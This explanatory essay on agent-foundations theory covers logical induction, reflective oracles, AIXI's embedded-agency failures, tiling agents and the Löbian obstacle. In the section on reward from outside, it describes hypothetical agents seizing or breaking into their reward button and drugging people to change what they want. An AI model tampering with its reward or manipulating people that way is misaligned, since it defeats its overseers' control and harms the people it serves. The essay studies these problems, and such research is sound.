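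MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". This understates the inefficiency, since even if the fund trades in only 100 statements, there are about 10²⁰⁰ combinations of prices in whole cents.

A better algorithm could be faster, but no algorithm that meets the criterion can run in polynomial time. The argument uses a program Cₙ that calculates the market's day-n price for the statement "Cₙ outputs 1". Cₙ outputs 0 if that price is above $0.50 and 1 otherwise. If the prices took only polynomial time to calculate, an efficient trader could also calculate them, work out what Cₙ outputs, and make at least $0.50 on every bet.

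### What the prices are guaranteed to learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of these prices from the criterion alone. The price of every provable statement tends to $1, and that of every disprovable statement tends to $0. This is a weak guarantee, since a reasoner could achieve it by waiting for proofs. The stronger results concern sequences of statements.

Suppose the nth run of some program always outputs an even number, but takes 2ⁿ steps. The day-n price of "the nth run outputs an even number" must still tend to $1, although an efficient trader cannot finish the run by day n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares for less than $1 and collect $1 on each when its run finished. The prices therefore come to reflect patterns before the deductive process can verify the individual cases, provided that an efficient program can write the statements down.

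The algorithm also learns its own prices without paradox. The program Cₙ does the opposite of what its price suggests, like the contrary machine that made the reflective oracle toss a coin, and the price tends to $0.50. If it stayed at $0.60, a trader could profit by selling, because the statement would be false. But when the price is extremely close to $0.50, a trader whose trades vary continuously with the price can't react very differently to prices just above and just below $0.50. This restriction on traders prevents the paradox, as the coin toss does for the oracle.

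The outputs of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on also form a computable sequence like the one in Putnam's argument. The day-n price never predicts the nth output much better than a coin flip, though later prices become correct once the deductive process has run the program. Putnam's argument applies to every computable method, including logical induction, whose standard excludes only the mistakes that an efficient trader could exploit.

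All these guarantees are about the long run. We can replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the market will still satisfy the criterion. The criterion only determines what a reasoner must eventually get right across a whole series of questions, so it doesn't determine the right probability for the tenth digit of √10 after one minute, even though questions like that motivated it. Two logical inductors can give very different answers on any particular day, as two Solomonoff priors can.

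### Comparing the two solutions

A programmer can now write code for both abilities. The search for a reflective oracle belongs in the third grade of solutions because no finite computer can complete it, although its answers eventually stop changing. The logical induction algorithm belongs in the second grade because it finishes computing each day's prices, but it would need an impossibly large computer for all but the simplest cases.

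Reflective oracles and logical induction give up different things. With a reflective oracle, an agent can still respond optimally to its beliefs, even when its environment contains equally powerful agents, but all the agents must share the same incomputable oracle. Logical induction needs no oracle, and a reasoner can use it alone. However, it meets a weaker standard than having coherent probabilities at every moment, and its guarantee covers only traders less powerful than the reasoner.

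The purpose of a reflective oracle is to show that perfect Bayesian agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, which the impossibility theorems had put in doubt. The existence proof alone is enough to show this, even though no real agent would ever consult such an oracle. The search procedure also lets us approach these beliefs step by step, but it doesn't give two separate agents a way to arrive at the same ones.

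Logical induction doesn't provide that method either. Suppose two logical inductors play matching pennies and each bases its move on its prices for that day. Those prices take longer than polynomial time to calculate, so the other inductor's guarantees don't ensure that it will predict them before the round ends. It can calculate them only afterwards.

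## Agents inside their environment: where a specification is still missing

Reflective oracles let an agent predict others as powerful as itself, but these agents are still separate from the world they act on and interact with it only through actions and percepts. A robot is not separate in this way, because the world can heat, damage or rewrite the parts that do its computing.

### What AIXI leaves out

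*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't hold even one complete hypothesis about it in her head. It may contain copies of her, and she can alter her own brain.

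AIXI is like Alexei. It considers only programs that read its actions and return percepts, and no such program can change how AIXI chooses its next action. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose AIXI controls the robot and has a record of what the robot actually did. After each visit to such a room, the record shows that bad actions led to low rewards. It contains no evidence against good actions there, so AIXI plans to go back in and behave properly. It never learns that it will misbehave again, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them.

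Some common objections are weaker than this one. Soares described a box that holds ten prizes and normally gives out one. An agent can get all ten by doing a very long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects that the agent is heating up. Soares argued that AIXI can't conceive of thinking as producing heat. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs will learn that some of them are followed by heat, as it learns any other consequence. The approximation faces a new kind of problem only if the heat makes the hardware take actions that the agent didn't choose.

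### A residual term for everything else

We could try to repair AIXI by adding a term to its formula:

value of action a = AIXI's expected reward after a + R(a),

where R(a) is the expected value of all the effects that a has on the agent itself. This is the kind of added term that Yudkowsky warns against, since R(a) has a name and no definition.

Suppose we try to calculate R for the robot's decision to enter a radioactive room. We need to know what the robot will do once its bits have flipped, so we need a model of its hardware, including the program that is doing this calculation. We also have to decide whether it is very good or very bad if the damaged robot sits in a corner while its reward counter shows the maximum. The formula specifies neither the model nor the value of that outcome, and a halting oracle wouldn't supply them, so two programmers could write agents that behave quite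 differently and each claim to have implemented the formula.

Researchers have specified a few of the effects that R was supposed to cover. AIXI's recursive value function covers environments that end. Wyeth and Hutter handled another case with a function f, which takes the action the agent chose and returns the action that occurs. Their "hardened AIXI" recalculates its past choices at every step, so it can attribute any difference between the chosen and actual actions to the environment. The robot's history would then include facts such as "chose left, went right", which a program can learn to predict. Neither approach covers damage to the calculation that chooses the action.

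### A reward that arrives from outside

AIXI's reward also comes from outside the formula, which may leave a similar gap. Demski and Garrabrant imagine that AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. Suppose they press it on 60% of steps when the agent works honestly, but an agent that seized the button could press it on every step. Over a long enough life, the agent gets more reward by seizing the button, even if the attempt takes a while. Moving the button into a sealed box inside the agent gives the agent the same incentive to break into the box.

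Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in 2011. His agent has a function U that scores possible futures, and it evaluates every plan with its current U. A future in which the agent holds the button and no work gets done scores badly, so the agent has no reason to seize the button. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this change removes a problem that had survived many other fixes. But somebody still has to write U. A few lines are enough for chess, whereas nobody knows how to write a U for "what people want". An agent that learns U from people may find it easier to change what they want than to provide it, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

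AIXI's definition takes the reward as an input and determines what to do with any sequence of rewards, so it has no gap here. The gap appears when someone offers AIXI as a solution to a different problem, building an agent that does what people want. That solution relies on the reward signal being right, but nothing defines what would make it right, so the signal serves as an unspecified oracle. Dewey's design has the same gap, but it is easier to see because the programmer must write down the function U.

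### Approving a successor by simulating it

A proposal can also be fully specified and still avoid the problem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 draft paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a tile on a floor.

An agent can't use exact simulation to decide whether to trust an equally capable successor, because the simulator must be larger than what it simulates. Suppose an agent has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and needs one of them to manage the simulation. Its successor can then have at most 999 gigabytes, the next one 998, and so on, so there can be no more successors after 1,000 generations. An agent trying to improve itself needs successors with more memory. Checking ten years of a successor's decisions on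 hardware of the same speed would also delay switching it on by at least ten years.

Yudkowsky advises turning this dissatisfaction into a further requirement. The agent must approve its successor from general knowledge of how the successor makes decisions, without knowing what those decisions will be. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection. People do it all the time. Before visiting a new city, we plan the drive but not each step on foot, and trust our later selves to decide the rest.

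### Approving a successor by proof

Mathematical proof looks like the right tool, since one proof can cover infinitely many cases. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and suppose that "safe" has an exact definition in S. Agent 1 takes an action only if it has proved in S that the action is safe. It wants to build Agent 2, which follows the same rule with the same system. Agent 1 reasons as follows:

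1. From Agent 2's code, it can prove that if Agent 2 takes an action b, then S proves that b is safe.
2. It needs to prove that if Agent 2 takes an action b, then b is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ" only when S can prove φ itself.
5. Agent 1 can therefore fill the gap only for actions that it could prove safe on its own, and it would have to go through them one at a time.

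This is the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that S does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction that followed from "φ is false" would give a proof of φ in S. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so S proves φ. Conversely, Gödel's result is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out.

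*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in S. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, but it can't conclude from the report that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

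We could let the machine act on a proof that "S proves A" as well as on a proof of A. Weaver shows that this isn't enough when the machine needs a statement A(n) to hold for every number n. Let A(n) mean "n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". The machine can prove that, for every n, S proves A(n). If n doesn't encode such a proof, S can confirm this with a finite check. If n does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But "A(n) holds for every n" means that S is consistent, which S cannot prove.

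Agent 1 could instead use a stronger system that proves S reliable. Agent 2 would then have to reason in a weaker system than Agent 1, and Agent 3 in a weaker one still, which is the same problem of shrinking successors. Agents that trust their successors for no reason have the opposite problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. If an agent has to press a button at some point and is sure that its later self will press it, it can wait until tomorrow. It can reason the same way every day and never press the button.

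The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and constructs two logics that avoid this.

### Ways around the obstacle

Weaver's own solution adds the term "assertible" for a statement that has a perfect rational justification. Anything true is assertible in this system, but the system has no general rule that anything assertible is true. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and if S is sound, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. A machine with permission to act on assertible statements can therefore rely on its assistant. The designers still have to believe that S is sound when they grant that permission, so the machine's trust in its assistant depends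 on that belief.

Real agents search only for proofs of limited length, but they still face the difficulty because a version of Löb's theorem applies to such proofs. Andrew Critch proved this version in 2019, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives it from a weaker assumption about the resources needed to check proofs. Roughly, suppose S can show, for each statement in an infinite series, that the statement is true if it has a short enough proof. Then S already has short proofs of all but finitely many of the statements. An agent can establish that proofs up to one fixed length are reliable by checking every one, but that again requires exhaustive search. The theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma when it finds a short proof that the other player will cooperate. Two copies of this program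 will both cooperate if they can search far enough.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on self-improvement that applies whether or not the agent uses proofs. They define a gate as any program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version of an agent. In their simplest case, a version scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose the present version scores 0, and the new one runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a version that is no better or reject a real improvement. A gate that requires a proof of improvement avoids the first mistake but misses infinitely many real improvements.

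This construction fails if the gate judges each version only by what it does within a time limit, because the new version can't finish running the gate in time. Moser and colleagues found a different problem with such time limits. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but slightly too slowly, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, all of which the gate scored correctly, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the agent can solve only five of the ten tasks.

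The more ambitious hope is that agents that reason with probabilities avoid the Löbian obstacle altogether. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch tiling theorems. Its agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

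In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. If the results depend only on how the agent behaves, it can achieve anything by choosing the right policy that it could achieve by rewriting itself, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and has no later self to trust.

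The other version chooses one response at a time, and it can have good reason to change itself. Suppose the agent presses a button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. The theorem for this version assumes that such coordination failures don't occur, and it allows only self-modifications that change the response to a single observation. It also assumes that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it doesn't know what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost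 breaks the rule against predicting the successor.

They want to replace these assumptions with a realistic account of limited reasoning, starting from logical induction. But a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its early beliefs. They conjecture that some extra conditions would be enough for a better theorem. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the project, concedes that the work is a long way from giving practical advice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as preventing full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

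### Joint AIXI

A separate question is whether AIXI can take account of its own place in the world by predicting its actions along with everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct approach, called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. This was reasonable because joint AIXI's hypotheses do not include its own actions, just as AIXI's hypotheses do not include a second AIXI.

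Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary chose them, and test the predictor on an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor's probability for the correct reward never settles at 1. AIXI's own mixture, which treats actions as given inputs, does learn this environment, so the usual complaint is right in this case. But if we normalise the predictions to sum to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Together, the two theorems show why the unnormalised predictor fails in the copying environment. It comes to give almost no probability to the wrong reward, but it repeatedly gives a non-negligible probability to the history ending at that point.

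We can't tell from either theorem how joint AIXI would behave if we ran it, because its own choices may never produce a sequence that defeats it. It is also unknown whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter mention a much more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just some of the bits on the environment's tape. The model seems to capture every way the world can affect an agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

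### An agent that predicts itself

Wyeth proposes replacing joint AIXI's predictor with a mixture over machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent's hypotheses then include its own behaviour, so it can learn to predict itself. Like Self-AIXI, this "self-reflective AIXI" chooses each action assuming that it will later behave as it predicts.

This agent can learn to avoid the radioactive rooms. Suppose staying outside earns 0.5, and going in earns 1 if the robot behaves properly there and 0 if it doesn't. If it has behaved properly on only two visits in ten, it values going in at about 0.2 and stays outside. AIXI, which plans to behave properly, values going in at 1.

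The drawback is that the agent may underestimate how well it will act later. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. An agent that only predicts its later actions may consider it too likely that it will sink, so it stays ashore and never learns whether it would have swum.

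Wyeth tried to prove that the agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep following the same decision rule. In a note on the theorem, he now says that the proof is broken because the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The island example suggests why. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it follows its rule, and the rule is to stay ashore. Jumping contradicts its most trusted hypothesis, so when it imagines jumping, whatever unlikely hypotheses remain determine what it expects to happen in the water.

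Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar failure in an agent that reasons by proof. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0" has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and in logic a false condition implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence then has a proof, so the agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough.

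Self-reflective AIXI also inherits AIXI's unlimited computing power, so it would have no use for a calculator or a notepad. Wyeth no longer believes that AIXI's theory can directly address how to reason with limited resources. He even asks whether the best behaviour for an unbounded agent inside its world is well defined. Every agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too, so a theory of such unbounded agents could be a "theory of nothing". We could study what happens as computing power grows, but the answer might depend on how that power is divided between the agent and the rest of the world.

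### Three questions for a theoretical paper

These cases suggest three questions to ask of a proposed solution. Is any part of it undefined? Which difficulties does it remove by assumption? Would the result still hold if computation were limited?

| Proposal | Undefined | Assumed away | With limited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a residual term | The term | Nothing else about the agent, since the term is meant to cover it | There is nothing to approximate |
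| AIXI as an agent that does what people want | Which rewards would be right | That the agent can seize the signal | The gap remains |
| Approval by exact simulation | Nothing, once the goal is exact | Successors as large as the agent | Fails for lack of memory |
| Approval by proof | Nothing, once "safe" is exact | Uncertainty about the world | The obstacle remains |
| Updateless agents that choose one response at a time | Nothing in the theorem | Failures of coordination and most self-modifications | Unknown |
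| Self-reflective AIXI | Nothing, once we fix an oracle and a prior | The cost of thinking | Unknown |

The first question is the easiest to answer, because we can try to write code for each symbol in turn. The second takes more judgement, since a correct formula can still solve the wrong problem. Yudkowsky's warning signs are that the paper was very easy to write and that the problem still seems as puzzling as before. A more reliable test is whether the proposal handles the simplest case that made the problem hard, such as a successor with as much memory as the agent.

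The third question applies to negative results too. The Löbian obstacle still holds when we limit the length of proofs. The impossibility theorem of Moser and colleagues no longer applies when we limit the time for testing, but true performance slowly declines instead. That decline is the greater concern for anyone designing a real testing procedure.

A proposal can do well on the first question and still fail, as the agent that takes the $5 does. But because that agent's code is exact, we can prove that it fails. The broken theorem about self-reflective AIXI was useful in the same way, because it was precise enough to locate the error.

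The main objection to judging work like this is that every new subject begins with vague ideas, and demanding code early could lead people to abandon good ones. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey that raises many more questions than it answers. Judged as a solution, it would do badly, yet Wyeth took up its complaints and tried to make them rigorous. Weaver expected some readers to dismiss assertibility as meaningless or too vague to analyse, and thought the best answer was to write down axioms for it. He could do that only because philosophers had discussed the idea before anyone had axioms for it.

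Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He thinks researchers sometimes have to discuss an undefined quantity and ask what properties it should have, and he notes that the tiling problem existed only on paper for about nine years. He thinks the mistake is believing that the quantity is already well specified. On this view, a paper that names an undefined quantity and lists the properties it should have is a good description of a problem, and the questions above are objections to it only if it is presented as a solution.

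This answers the objection for published claims, but the temptation to work on whatever is easiest to formalise remains. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty with proofs might be an artefact of the logical setting. The tiling theorems for agents that use probabilities suggest that he was partly right, because Löb's theorem no longer blocks these agents, though they run into other difficulties. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating what their formal version omits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does this when it lists its requirements for a theory of embedded agents and says that they don't cover cases where the environment or the agent itself can rewrite the agent's policy.
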